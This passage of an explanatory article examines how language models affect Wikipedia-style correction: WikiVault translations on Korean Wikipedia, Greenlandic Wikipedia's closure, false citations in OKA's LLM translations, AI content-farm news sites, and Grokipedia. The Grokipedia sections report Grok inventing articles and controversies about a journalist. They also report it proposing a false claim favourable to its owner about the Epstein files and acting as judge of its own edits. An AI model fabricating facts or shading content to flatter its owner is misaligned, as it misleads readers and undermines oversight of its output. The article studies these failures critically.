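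WikiVault edits to existing articles did prompt some further edits by people. The researchers matched 1,767 of these articles with similar ones and compared them before and after the WikiVault edit. In the following week, the WikiVault articles were 8.2 percentage points more likely to be edited by a person. The difference fell to 3.1 points in the second week and was no longer statistically significant by the fourth. Before the WikiVault edit, people had edited fewer than 3% of these articles in any given week. If an error was still there after the first month, it might therefore be a long time before anyone edited the article again, and that editor might not notice the error.

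In their first two weeks, new WikiVault articles had about 30% more views than the articles they were matched with, but by weeks 11 and 12 they had only about half as many. Song and colleagues did not check the WikiVault articles against their sources, so nobody knows how many false statements readers saw.

### A queue for review

Korean Wikipedia already had a category for translations that nobody had reviewed, and editors held events to repair the worst ones. WikiVault added articles to review without adding reviewers. One editor said the community had expected this problem, but not on such a scale.

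The 7,607 articles arrived over about 42.6 weeks, or roughly 179 a week. If volunteers had reviewed 100 a week, they would have finished 4,260 and left about 3,350 unchecked. If they reviewed the oldest first, they would have taken more than 33 weeks to reach a translation published at the end of that period.

The 100 reviews a week are an assumption, since the study gives no rate. One interviewee counted 3,366 unreviewed translations, which is close to 3,350 only by coincidence. That count covers the general category of unreviewed translations, and the study does not report how many came from WikiVault.

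It is also unclear how thorough a completed review is, because an article can leave the queue after either a close check or a light one. One editor compared the English original with both WikiVault's version and Google Translate's before deciding what to change. Another could hardly tell WikiVault's translations from their own and saw no need for an extensive review.

Editors created a separate category for unreviewed WikiVault translations and formed a team to work through them. When the backlog persisted, people began to ask whether the tool should produce articles so quickly. An editor who valued WikiVault feared "a more extreme proposal to ban AI altogether", and proposed limiting how many translations each person could make in a day and letting administrators restrict people who abused the tool. After a public discussion, the community introduced a daily limit per user on 23 February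 2026.

Whether a limit shrinks the queue depends on how fast people review. The next table starts with a backlog of 3,350 and again assumes 100 reviews a week.

| New translations a week | Backlog after a year |
|---|---|
| 179 | about 7,460 |
| 100 | 3,350 |
| 50 | 750 |
| 0 | none (cleared in 34 weeks) |

Even cutting translations from 179 articles a week to 100 would only stop the queue from growing. To clear it, editors would have to find more reviewers or write fewer translations than they review, perhaps for a year or more.

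A daily limit per person may not achieve that. Between 10 and 20 editors used WikiVault in a typical week. If 15 editors had shared the 179 articles equally, each would have made about 12 a week, or fewer than two a day, so a limit of five a day, for example, would not have affected anyone. It would have reduced the total only if a few people had been producing far more than the rest, and each new user would have raised the possible total. A limit on the whole site's output, adjusted to the number of reviews in the previous week, would control the queue more directly, but volunteers would have to compete for places.

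The data in the study end on the day the limit took effect, so they can't show whether it worked.

### What came across from English Wikipedia

Translators inherit many decisions, some of them small, that English Wikipedia's editors made for their own readers. English Wikipedia spells some Central Asian names by way of Russian, and one Korean administrator changes them back to their Uzbek or other local forms. Another editor adds background because English articles often assume that readers know the context.

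Other decisions concern neutrality. English Wikipedia may call an athlete "one of the world's best" if a good source does. The administrator thinks the phrase breaks Korean Wikipedia's version of the neutral point of view rule even with a source, so an accurate translation can import a judgment that Korean editors might reject. The choice of facts can also be a problem. One editor thought the English article on Malaysia was well written but might not match how Malaysians see their country or what Korean readers need to know.

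Since WikiVault arrived, the administrator has noticed more editors who treat English Wikipedia's article style and summary tables as "100% correct". This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, because editors who start with a finished Korean version of the English article have to do extra work to change its structure.

Translators carry over English Wikipedia's sources in the same way. One interviewee generally did not question them because English editors are "well trained in evaluating sources". Another was impressed that even the article on *Six*, a fairly niche musical, had around 120 references. A third checked sources that were free online but often could not get library books in Korea, and concluded that "ultimately, you have to trust it."

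This trust is understandable, but a long list of references is weak evidence that anybody has checked them. Even most of the featured articles that Bayer checked with ChatGPT contained an error. Someone who sees a translated footnote in the Korean article may also assume that the Korean editor has read the cited book, when that editor has relied on an English editor who may not have read it either.

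Correcting a Wikipedia article does not update its existing translations. If someone had translated the article on the skyscraper 70 Pine Street into Korean while it gave the wrong number of floors, the Korean version would have kept the error after an editor corrected the English one, until a Korean editor noticed the change and repeated it. Because the WikiVault tag shows which articles were translated with the tool, software could compare each one with the current English version and list the facts that have changed since the translation. Editors would still need to check those facts, since neither version would necessarily be right.

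Some Korean editors responded by working on subjects that WikiVault couldn't help with. One traveled to Gongju and Buyeo to take photographs and collect local material. After people on the main forum worried that the Korean edition might become "a mirror of English Wikipedia", volunteers organized an event to write about Korean subjects. At an event on Korean food, an editor had WikiVault draft an article on *gochujang-jjigae*, a chili-paste stew. The draft relied on blogs and columns that Wikipedia doesn't accept, so the editor had to find new sources almost from scratch.

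The amount of text added to articles with no English counterpart stayed fairly stable after WikiVault's release. The editors who feared an imbalance may have prevented it, or it may not have been developing. But WikiVault had only 55 users, so this result doesn't show what would happen if most editors used it.

### Why Korean editors could respond

Song and colleagues name three conditions that helped the community learn from the experiment: legitimacy, limitations and legibility. WikiVault had legitimacy because it came from within the community and did a job that Korean editors already wanted done. Its makers limited it by restricting access at the start. The edit tag and the category of unreviewed articles made its effects legible by letting everyone see how much work the tool was creating.

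The case for legibility is the strongest of the three. Without the tag, editors could have complained about a growing number of odd translations, but they could not easily have counted them or assigned them to a team. The researchers could not have done their study either. On English Wikipedia, where people mostly use chatbots without saying so, even the share of new articles written by machine is uncertain.

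The limitations were less successful, because they restricted who could use the tool but not how much they could publish. The limit on output came almost ten months later, when there was already a backlog. Legitimacy is harder to assess, because WikiVault's makers belonged to the community but avoided a public debate until the tool existed. People may have accepted it because an insider built it, or because it was already useful when they heard of it.

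The interviews can't settle this because all ten interviewees had used WikiVault, and editors who avoided it may see things differently. After one interview, the researchers invited the interviewee to become a co-author because of that person's knowledge of the community. As a reasonable precaution, the new co-author did not analyze their own interview, and the others checked interpretations against the remaining interviews and the public edit records. But because Yoo is also an author, the study's counts from public records are safer to rely on than its account of why the community accepted the tool. The researchers themselves consider it unsettled whether WikiVault was good for Korean Wikipedia.

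### An encyclopedia with almost no one to check it

Korean Wikipedia had about 500 active editors in a typical week, and presumably nearly all of them could tell when a Korean sentence sounded wrong. Greenlandic Wikipedia had almost no one who could judge Greenlandic sentences this way. The language is official in Greenland and has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed to its Wikipedia in two decades.

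Most of the text on Greenlandic Wikipedia came from people who did not speak the language and used machine translation, according to Eurac Research's *Greenland*, which draws on a 2025 MIT report. The software produced grammatical errors, meaningless words and absurd factual claims. Kenneth Wehr, who tried to rescue the site, found that many pages looked like Greenlandic only to people who did not speak it.

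Almost any fluent reader could have spotted these errors at once, unlike Zhemao's invented silver mine. They lasted because fluent readers were not editing the site. The people adding text could not read it well enough to see the errors, so a notice telling them to review their translations would have helped little.

On 12 September 2025 the Language Committee, a volunteer body that oversees the opening and closing of Wikimedia's language editions, accepted a proposal to close Greenlandic Wikipedia. MF-W announced the decision in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* (2025), explaining that most articles were short or unintelligible. Machine-written text had been appearing since the days of experimental Greenlandic translation programs, and more recently it came from tools like Google Translate. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in the language, had to keep finding and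 deleting it.

Korean Wikipedia's safeguards would not have saved Greenlandic Wikipedia. An edit tag could have listed suspicious pages for the administrator, but there was no team to rewrite them. A daily limit low enough for one person to keep up with would have allowed very few articles, and the existing nonsense would still have needed replacing.

The committee also worried about harm to Greenlandic itself. Learners could pick up invented words from the site, and developers might train translation models on text containing them. Those models could then produce the same words for the next person adding an article.

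Closing an encyclopedia is a drastic correction that removes the good articles along with the bad. The committee planned to move whatever remained to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop new language editions, so Greenlandic speakers could start again there. Few had shown any interest so far, and the committee noted that attitudes to the project in Greenland seemed negative.

### Paid translators on English Wikipedia

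English Wikipedia has far more people to check translations, but it has also had to restrict some translations. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a nonprofit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles using language models for most of the translation. In March 2026, 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* reported that editors had found false citations in OKA's translations.

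A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family of French nobles cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but Lebleu found that the page did not mention the family. Lebleu then checked the first few translations on a list, to avoid picking only bad examples, and soon found more errors. Some articles had swapped sources or gained sentences with no source. The one on the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs that cited unrelated material.

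Unlike the Greenlandic errors, a swapped footnote doesn't make a sentence sound wrong. A patroller who reads only English would see a plausible statement with a plausible source. But an editor can often find the error without reading any of the books, by comparing the translation's footnotes with those in the original article. If the French article cites one book for a sentence and the English translation cites another, the editor should investigate the difference.

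OKA's translators copied articles into general chatbots and pasted the results back, which may have made such errors more likely and sometimes broke the formatting as well. WikiVault has separate steps for preserving references and links, which should make footnotes less likely to move or change. But nobody has compared the two methods' error rates, so this is only a plausible explanation.

In a public spreadsheet, OKA asked its translators to improve the opening sections of articles with Gemini or ChatGPT, and warned them not to change any content unless they had confirmed that the chatbot was right. OKA had earlier recommended Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, until its own study found ChatGPT and Claude more accurate. Editors complained that many of the translators had poor English and either didn't read through their work or couldn't see what was wrong with it.

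The translators also had limited time. In a job advertisement, OKA offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their length. A translator who worked 40 hours and produced 20 articles would have two hours for each. Checking 20 citations in an article at three minutes each would take one of those hours. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that OKA pays by the hour, sets no fixed quota and puts quality before speed. He acknowledged that output in some of the problem cases was unusually high for the hours worked, and that this should have been a warning sign.

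English Wikipedia's editors let the project continue but set rules for its translators. If an OKA translator receives four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification, administrators will block that person after the next example. Editors may then delete the translator's work without checking each article, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it.

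The Korean limit applies to everyone who uses WikiVault, including people who make no mistakes, without anyone having to find an error first. The OKA rule doesn't restrict careful translators, but it takes effect only after volunteers have found five failures and checked the sources. A translator who publishes 5 to 20 articles a week could add between 130 and 520 in six months before anyone finds the fifth failure. The power to delete the translator's other articles without checking them is therefore important.

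Zimmermann would prefer the same standards for all editors, but accepted that people often expect more of an organized, funded project. Lebleu worried that more uncertainty about the translators' duties could leave them with too many responsibilities, since they are independent contractors and may lack employee protections.

OKA has since added a second check, in which a different language model compares each finished draft with the original and looks for omissions and discrepancies. 404 Media objected that using AI to check AI often fails. Zimmermann agreed that it can, but said the second model would supplement human review. OKA reports promising first results but gives no figures. Comparing two versions of an article is easier for a model than finding and judging an outside source, and it should catch a swapped footnote or an added paragraph. The check will not catch a false statement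 already in the French article, because the translation will match the original.

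## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written and corrected by a language model

OKA uses a second language model to check translations, but people still decide what to publish. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), leaves those decisions to the company's language model, Grok. Grok also writes the articles and suggests changes, and it decides whether to accept each suggestion, including those from readers.

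Grokipedia launched on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles in English. By August 2026 it had more than six million, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). English Wikipedia has about seven million.

Musk considers Wikipedia politically biased and presented Grokipedia as the remedy. He said that Grok looks at a source such as a Wikipedia page, determines "what is true, partially true or false, or missing", and rewrites the page accordingly (Fortune, 2025). He later said the team had told Grok to do this with Wikipedia's top million articles (Tuquero, 2025).

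### What Grok copied and what it changed

The most complete comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia covers Grokipedia's first version. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles in the three days after launch and matched them by title with articles in English Wikipedia. Of the Grokipedia articles, 56% carried a notice that their content was adapted from Wikipedia.

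To measure similarity, the researchers cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens (words or parts of words). A small language model converted each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two passages with nearly the same meaning scored close to 1. Articles with the notice averaged 0.90 against their Wikipedia counterparts, compared with 0.77 for articles without it.

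Some articles without the notice were also copied from Wikipedia. The entry on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in India repeated Wikipedia's text, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports that later versions appear to rely less directly on Wikipedia's wording.

Two articles can have a high similarity score and still differ in accuracy. Changing "thirteenth child" to "fourteenth child" in a sentence about Mendeleev would barely change the score.

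Measured by its outline, the median article without the notice was 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited about twice as many sources but had fewer footnotes for its length. Taha Yasseri compared 1,800 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles with their Grokipedia counterparts and found that Grokipedia's were longer and less densely referenced. Triedman and Mantzarlis quote his conclusion that Grokipedia "privileges fluency and narrative over attribution".

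They also compared source quality using English Wikipedia's list of frequently disputed sources, in which "blacklisted" is the worst category.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

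The last two rows exaggerate the difference somewhat, because an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. Wikipedia's editors wrote the list, as Musk's supporters could object, but the researchers got a similar result with reliability scores from outside Wikipedia. By those scores, 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations went to the better-rated sites, compared with 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times, a tiny share of the total, and Wikipedia never did. But 19 of Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites were academic, compared with two of Wikipedia's. Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia Foundation, as disclosed in the paper, and the data are public.

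Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, compared slant in 374 pairs of articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories. They had a language model label each sentence in the opening sections for praise and for emphasis on conflict. The two encyclopedias' scores were moderately correlated (0.41 to 0.65, depending on the topic). Exceptions included the articles on Donald Trump, Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, which had more praise and less controversy in Grokipedia. These results don't establish which articles give each view its due weight.

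Sometimes the order of an article alone raises the question. The Intercept (2025) compared two versions of Grokipedia's entry on Adolf Hitler and found that the newer one first mentioned the Holocaust thousands of words in.

None of these studies measured accuracy, and nobody seems to have given Grokipedia a blind expert test like *Nature*'s. The closest thing is the opinion of one experienced reader, Adair (2026), who in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* found two entries about himself, one of which mixed him up with a baseball coach of the same name.

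### How a reader asks for a correction

A Grokipedia reader with an account can suggest a correction by highlighting a sentence, clicking "Suggest Edit" and filling in a short form, as *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2* describes. The reader summarizes the change and can add new wording and sources. The suggestion appears in the article's public log as "in review". Grok marks it "approved" or "rejected" and gives a written reason, and an approved change should later become "implemented". In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes.

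| Step | English Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Making the change | Almost anyone, immediately | Grok, after approving a suggestion |
| Deciding whether it stays | Other editors, by consensus | Grok |
| Giving a reason | An edit comment or a discussion | Grok's written explanation |
| Keeping a record | Every version of the page | A log of suggestions and decisions |
| Appealing | Talk page, noticeboard or request for comment | Another suggestion to Grok |

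Grokipedia's editing decisions come with more explanation than Wikipedia's, though not necessarily better explanation. A Wikipedia editor can revert a newcomer's edit with a two-word comment or none, while Grok may write a long paragraph.

Grokipedia's log of suggestions is much less useful than Wikipedia's edit history because readers can't use it to compare any two versions of an article. People who wanted to show what a Grokipedia page used to contain have had to rely on copies in the Wayback Machine, an independent archive of web pages.

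### The articles Charlie Savage never wrote

Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, found his own Grokipedia entry in January 2026. He writes in *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026) that the basic biography was accurate and more detailed than Wikipedia's, but that much of the section on controversies was fiction.

One passage concerned Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer. It described an article by Savage from 30 July 2020 and a response a few days later in the conservative magazine National Review. The response supposedly accused Savage of quoting selectively from Clinesmith's plea agreement. Neither article existed, and there was no plea agreement yet, because Clinesmith pleaded guilty on 19 August. In the real dispute, Savage had criticized Andy McCarthy of National Review for getting facts wrong. The entry's footnote led to a piece in which McCarthy conceded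 the main point.

A reader using the name Virginia Belmont, who had already suggested more than 100 edits to Grokipedia, offered to try to get the entry fixed. According to Savage's follow-up post, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), Belmont first asked Grok to read his original post, confirm that it was accurate and make any necessary corrections. Grok rejected the request as too vague. It added that Savage, the subject of the article, had published the post himself and might be trying to counter criticism, and that no independent source confirmed the errors.

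Savage thought this policy was reasonable in general but impossible to satisfy in his case. Someone correcting the date of Pearl Harbor can cite a history book, but Savage had no such source to show that an imaginary article was never published.

On the second attempt, Belmont challenged only the claim about selective quotation and added a Justice Department press release giving the date of the guilty plea. This time Grok approved deleting the claim and described the same blog post as reliable because it came "from the subject of the article". The new evidence in the press release makes the different decision understandable, but the blog post had not changed. Savage later got most of the other false claims corrected or removed.

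On Wikipedia, Belmont would not have needed the press release. Wikipedia puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a statement, so an editor who opened the footnote could have deleted the claim because the source didn't support it. Grok's first decision put the burden on the person asking for the deletion. That is a poor rule for an encyclopedia whose author sometimes invents things, since there is rarely any published evidence against an invented event. xAI could probably change the rule by instructing Grok differently, even if the model got no better at judging facts.

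Some errors in Grokipedia are sourced claims rather than hallucinations. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta describes an entry that falsely claimed her research team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The entry had a source for this claim, so shifting the burden of proof would not have been enough. Someone would still have had to show that the source was wrong.

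### What acceptance rates can show

CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis of Grokipedia's early logs by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. By the time the article came out that February, Grok was making more than three quarters of the suggestions. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

The center found that Grok sensibly rejected some suggestions. Grok proposed adding a dispute with a Fox News host to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's article, then rejected its own suggestion because the dispute was a "minor interpersonal conflict". Other suggestions were alarming. The day after the US government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, when they had mentioned him several times. CJR does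 not report whether Grok accepted the addition.

These rates show that Grok does not approve everything it proposes, but we can't tell from them whether the suggestions it rejects are the wrong ones. If 80 of 100 suggestions are correct and Grok accepts 67, it could have accepted 60 correct ones and 7 wrong ones, or 47 correct ones and all 20 wrong ones.

A larger sample has the same limitation. DiResta and Robertson collected 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. About 97% were tagged as factual updates, and Grok accepted 76.5% of these before it stopped making decisions in April. The researchers infer that people were not flooding the site with junk. That is plausible, but a false update can have the same tag as a true one, and only Grok judged the suggestions. To find out, someone would have to check a sample of accepted and rejected suggestions against the sources, and nobody seems to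 have published such a check.

A reader whose suggestion is rejected can also try again, as Belmont did. This helps people with good evidence, but it may help manipulators too. If each attempt to add a false claim had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance of succeeding within five attempts would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. On Wikipedia, someone who kept restoring the same false statement would probably face the same editor each time, and then an administrator.

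### When the writer is also the judge

A second check is most useful when it catches errors that the first one missed:

errors left = errors in the draft × share of errors the judge misses

If a draft has 100 errors, a judge that misses 20% of them leaves 20, and one that misses 70% leaves 70. These percentages are invented, but there is good reason to expect a model to miss more of its own errors than an equally capable outsider would. A model that learned something false in training may well repeat the mistake when it reviews the article. If it searches the web again, it may also find the same bad page.

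Savage's case shows that the problem isn't absolute, because Grok deleted its own text when Belmont supplied a document that contradicted it. The risk is probably greatest when Grok reviews its own suggestions, because no outsider has contributed evidence. By early 2026, most suggestions came from Grok itself.

Human editors also share blind spots, as when both sides of an argument among Americans overlook other countries. On Wikipedia, a reader who notices can join the discussion and change the outcome with a good source, without needing a vote. Readers can supply sources to Grokipedia too, but the model that wrote the article also evaluates those sources.

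### Five months without corrections

In summer 2026, DiResta and Robertson noticed suggestions that had been "in review" for more than six weeks. To test whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, they submitted the simple fact that SpaceX had first sold shares to the public that June. Other readers had already suggested this, and their requests were waiting too.

On Grokipedia's page about ChatGPT, Grok had approved 12 suggestions on 24 April and had not approved or rejected any since. The pattern was the same on political pages and on a page about a second-division football club. Archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April showed no changes to the articles.

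By early August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting on the pages in the sample. New ones had been arriving at about 216 a week, so only about 3,200 would have arrived since the freeze. If both figures cover the same pages, most of the backlog predates the freeze, so Grok had probably been falling behind before it stopped.

The log had also become unreliable. On 14 March, Grokipedia seems to have rewritten its articles on a large scale. Each suggestion was attached to a passage, and when those passages disappeared, the software relabeled many accepted suggestions as "rejected". The Tow Center's older copy of the log shows ten approved suggestions for the article on the actress Prunella Scales from the week of the launch. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the suggested changes.

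xAI did not announce the freeze, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk's AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. The silence was hardest on a small group of enthusiasts. Just 13 people had made 42.6% of all the human suggestions, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000. Korean Wikipedia had a backlog too, but its editors could form a team to work on it and limit new translations. Grokipedia's contributors could only complain on Reddit and X.

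Grok resumed checking articles and processing readers' suggestions in September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Version 0.3 followed at the end of the month with a redesigned page for live edits, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). Neither report gives the share of the backlog that Grok has cleared. When Adair reviewed the site in November, he found that articles were still often out of date.

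### What the design does well

When Grokipedia's queue is working, a reader can get a decision in minutes without knowing any of Wikipedia's rules or customs. A model can also cover subjects that no volunteer has written about. Grokipedia reached six million articles in less than a year, though it had Wikipedia's text to start from. Adair thinks Grok is good at finding obscure details that Wikipedia lacks, and DiResta and Robertson call many of the articles thorough and well structured.

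This breadth has limits, because Grok finds much of its material on the open web, which lacks many good books and journals. Tech Policy Press' *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again* lists personal blogs and apparent content farms among the sources, alongside established news outlets.

Adair also liked the criticism section in his own entry, which he thought gave it some balance. In Savage's entry, that section contained most of the fiction. A model that always looks for criticism may add useful criticism when it exists and invent it when it doesn't. Savage thinks xAI programmed Grok to look for conservative criticism in particular. That fits what he found, but he inferred this from the article and had not seen Grok's instructions.

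Another attraction of Grokipedia is that a reader who disputes an article doesn't have to win over a faction of long-standing editors who watch the page. People blocked from Croatian Wikipedia might have welcomed a judge from outside the group that controlled it.

Grok is independent of the editors but not of its owner, which can change the model, its instructions and its rules on sources at any time. CJR cites a New York Times analysis that found Musk had altered the Grok chatbot's responses case by case. Readers can't rule out that he has done the same to a particular Grokipedia article, though the analysis isn't evidence that he has. Ryan McGrady, who studies internet platforms at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told CJR that Grokipedia is "unambiguously one person's encyclopedia project".

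### The model or the owner

A language model writes Grokipedia and a company controls it, both big differences from Wikipedia. Some of the earlier cases differ from Wikipedia in only one of these ways.

| | Open to a community's corrections | Controlled by one group or company |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | English Wikipedia | Croatian Wikipedia, about 2011 to 2020 |
| Written with a model | WikiVault articles on Korean Wikipedia | Grokipedia |

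Closed governance explains the lack of an independent appeal, since Croatian editors had the same problem when every author and judge was human. It also explains xAI's silence about the freeze. Savage's imaginary articles, however, came from the model. People invent sources too, as Zhemao did, but few would do it by accident while writing an otherwise accurate biography.

The freeze had something to do with both Grokipedia's ownership and its reliance on one system. Any owner can stop reviewing corrections, but at Grokipedia all the work stopped at once because a single system did all of it. When Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot, ClueBot NG, went down in 2011, volunteers still reverted most of the vandalism, but more slowly.

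Slant is the hardest error to trace to a cause. More praise for Republican politicians could come from Grok's training, the pages it finds, its instructions or a deliberate change by xAI, and outsiders can't tell which because they see only the finished article. Comparing the four cases in the table doesn't identify the cause, because they also differ in language, subject and size. For example, WikiVault's users were mostly experienced editors translating existing articles, which is much easier than writing six million articles.

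xAI could separate the two causes better by sending a random half of readers' suggestions to independent human judges and comparing their decisions with Grok's. Outsiders could do a rougher version by having people judge a sample of old suggestions without seeing what Grok decided. For suggestions made before the March rewrite, they would need the Tow Center's copy of the log, because the live one no longer reliably shows which ones Grok accepted.

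## The sources, readers and volunteers that correction needs

Grokipedia stopped correcting its articles for months because one system did all the work. Wikipedia spreads the work among many volunteers, but they need reliable sources to check articles against and readers to notice errors they miss. Language models are now affecting the sources, the readers and the volunteers.

### Twenty thousand news sites

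At the start of 2024 Jean-Marc Manach, a journalist at the French technology news site Next, began receiving Google Alerts for news sites he had never heard of. Their journalists turned out not to exist. According to The Media Online, some articles were French translations from outlets like Politico and Euronews. Others were real journalists' work, paraphrased by AI so that nobody could accuse the sites of duplicating it.

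Manach had found about 75 of these sites by May 2024. Next's list grew to 1,000 by January 2025 and nearly 20,000 by November 2026, according to *IA et faux médias* (Truong, 2026), an article Next wrote with Wikimédia France, the association that supports Wikipedia's volunteers in France. Part of that growth must come from more searching. Journalism students and the newspaper Libération helped Manach, and people have sent Next more than 5,000 reports through a free browser extension that warns them about listed sites.

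To identify the sites, Next checks them by eye rather than with an AI detector. *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025) lists some of the signs, such as authors who appear on no other site and have no LinkedIn page, and pictures that don't credit a named photographer or agency. Most of the owners are search-ranking specialists who earn money from advertising or from links that push other sites up in Google's results.

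In November 2026 Next and Wikimédia France announced that more than 30,000 references and footnotes in French Wikipedia led to 2,187 of the sites on Next's list, according to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026). Finding these references probably didn't require anyone to read the articles, because a reference to a web page contains its address, which software can compare with the list.

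A match of this kind identifies the site but doesn't show whether AI wrote the particular page. Some of the sites employed journalists before replacing them with AI without telling readers. A footnote from 2015 to one of those sites might lead to a good article, so the 30,000 may include some sound references. The count also leaves out references to AI-generated sites that Next hasn't found.

The list seems to be reliable. In 2025 Next gave Wikipedia's editors a first batch of just over 800 sites that articles cited, and the editors found no false positives. If they checked all 800, the true error rate is probably below about 0.4%, because a list with that many errors would pass such a test only about 4% of the time. However, the editors were deciding whether each site was acceptable as a source, and they would also have rejected a bad site written by people. Their checks are therefore weaker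 evidence that AI wrote every site than that none was a good source, which matters more to Wikipedia.

Volunteers planned to clean up references to 31 of the 2,187 sites in December 2026. At that rate, cleaning up references to all of them would take six years. Starting with the most-cited sites would remove a large share of the references sooner, but even reading 30,000 sources at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours.

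The partners also want to use a moderation tool to help keep out new references to such sites. Wikipedia's openness may be a disadvantage here, because a public list of blocked sites would help every editor but also let operators see which sites to abandon. In 2025 Manach was keeping the full list secret, because operators often move to new addresses once someone exposes them.

### When the footnote supports the sentence

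One false story on these sites said that banknotes would disappear in France from October 2025. If an editor had added this to an article about the euro and cited the site, the citation would have passed verification because, as with the claim about Chris Pratt, the source supports the sentence. Even Wiki Education's request for a quotation wouldn't have exposed the error.

To catch the error, someone has to ask whether anybody at the site checked the story. A second site that agrees may not help, because these sites copy and paraphrase other people's articles, and both may have used the same one.

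An honest editor could easily cite such a site. One user of Next's extension, looking for information about software, had to click through eight links before reaching a site that wasn't on the list. In April 2026, 23 million people in France visited at least one of the 232 sites that the audience-measurement company Médiamétrie tracked, according to *Les sites d'information générés par l'IA poursuivent leur progression* (2026) by GESTE, an association of French online publishers. Six months earlier the figure was 15.7 million, according to Krug and Manach's *Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (2025).

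Some of this increase of nearly half may come from measuring more sites. The earlier figure covered sites that Google's Discover news feed had recommended, while the later one also included sites recommended by Microsoft's MSN portal. In October 2025, people spent an average of only 75 seconds a day on the AI-generated sites, compared with more than 11 minutes on news sites in general.

Google told Waugh that its systems keep the vast majority of low-quality, mass-produced content out of Discover and keep search "99% spam-free". Google's claim and Manach's findings could both be true, because 1% of a very large number of results is still many pages.

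Many of these AI-written pages are probably right, since they paraphrase real reporting, but Wikipedia's editors can't redo that reporting themselves. They rely on publishers who check facts and correct mistakes, and Truong writes that probably nobody has proofread most of the material on these sites. A newspaper whose editors carefully check a model's drafts would be harder to judge. Next has also shifted its criterion a little. In December 2025 it described its list as sites generated "wholly or partly" by AI, and it now describes them as mostly AI-generated.

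Many of the cited sentences may be true, so deleting them along with the reference would lose good information, but leaving them without a source would give readers nothing to check. The best repair is usually to find and cite the original article that the site paraphrased, which takes much longer than removing a link.

### How an error might come back

Circular citation is older than language models. Someone puts a false statement into Wikipedia, a journalist copies it, and an editor later cites the journalist's article as proof. With a language model, the error can start outside Wikipedia. A model might write that Mendeleev was a fourteenth child, a website might publish the claim, and an editor might cite the website. A chatbot that draws on the Wikipedia article could then repeat the claim, and developers could train the next model on any of these texts.

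Most of these steps have happened, but to different statements.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A site publishes a false AI-generated story | The end of banknotes in France |
| Journalists elsewhere repeat such a story | A supposed annual inspection for cars more than ten years old |
| Wikipedia cites sites of this kind | More than 30,000 references in French Wikipedia |
| Chatbots use Wikipedia to answer questions | Common practice |
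| A later model learns the same false statement from these texts | A prediction |

None of these examples traces a single false sentence through the whole loop. It is also unknown how many false statements reached Wikipedia through the 30,000 references, because nobody has published a count. Manach, who has looked at thousands of these sites, told Waugh that more and more AI-generated content "is itself generated from AI-generated content". That experience gives the observation some weight, but there is no figure to support it.

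The prediction is plausible, though developers can filter their training data, and a model trained on one false statement among many true ones may not learn the false one. Readers can also discover some errors on their own. Anyone who paid in cash in November 2025 had good evidence against the banknote story. A wrong birth order is more likely to last, because nothing in a reader's daily life will contradict it.

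Edit histories can help editors detect circular sourcing. If a sentence appeared in Wikipedia in 2020 and the website it now cites published the same claim in 2025, the website may have taken it from Wikipedia. An editor should then look for an older source. This test won't catch an error that began on the website, and correcting Wikipedia won't correct the website, so another editor could cite it again.

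### Fewer people reading

Human traffic to Wikipedia has also fallen by 8%, while visits by AI companies' bots have grown, according to Kitson (2026), in *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*. Wales called the fall "meaningful" but "not a disaster". Donations fund Wikipedia, so it doesn't lose advertising money when fewer people visit.

If the decline is even across articles, its direct effect on corrections should be modest. If each reader of an article has the same small chance of fixing an error, then with 8% fewer readers, an error that would have lasted 100 days on average would last about 109. But the decline may well be uneven. A chatbot can replace a visit to look up one date more easily than an hour spent reading about the Yugoslav Wars, so articles that people mostly use for quick facts could lose far more than 8% of their readers.

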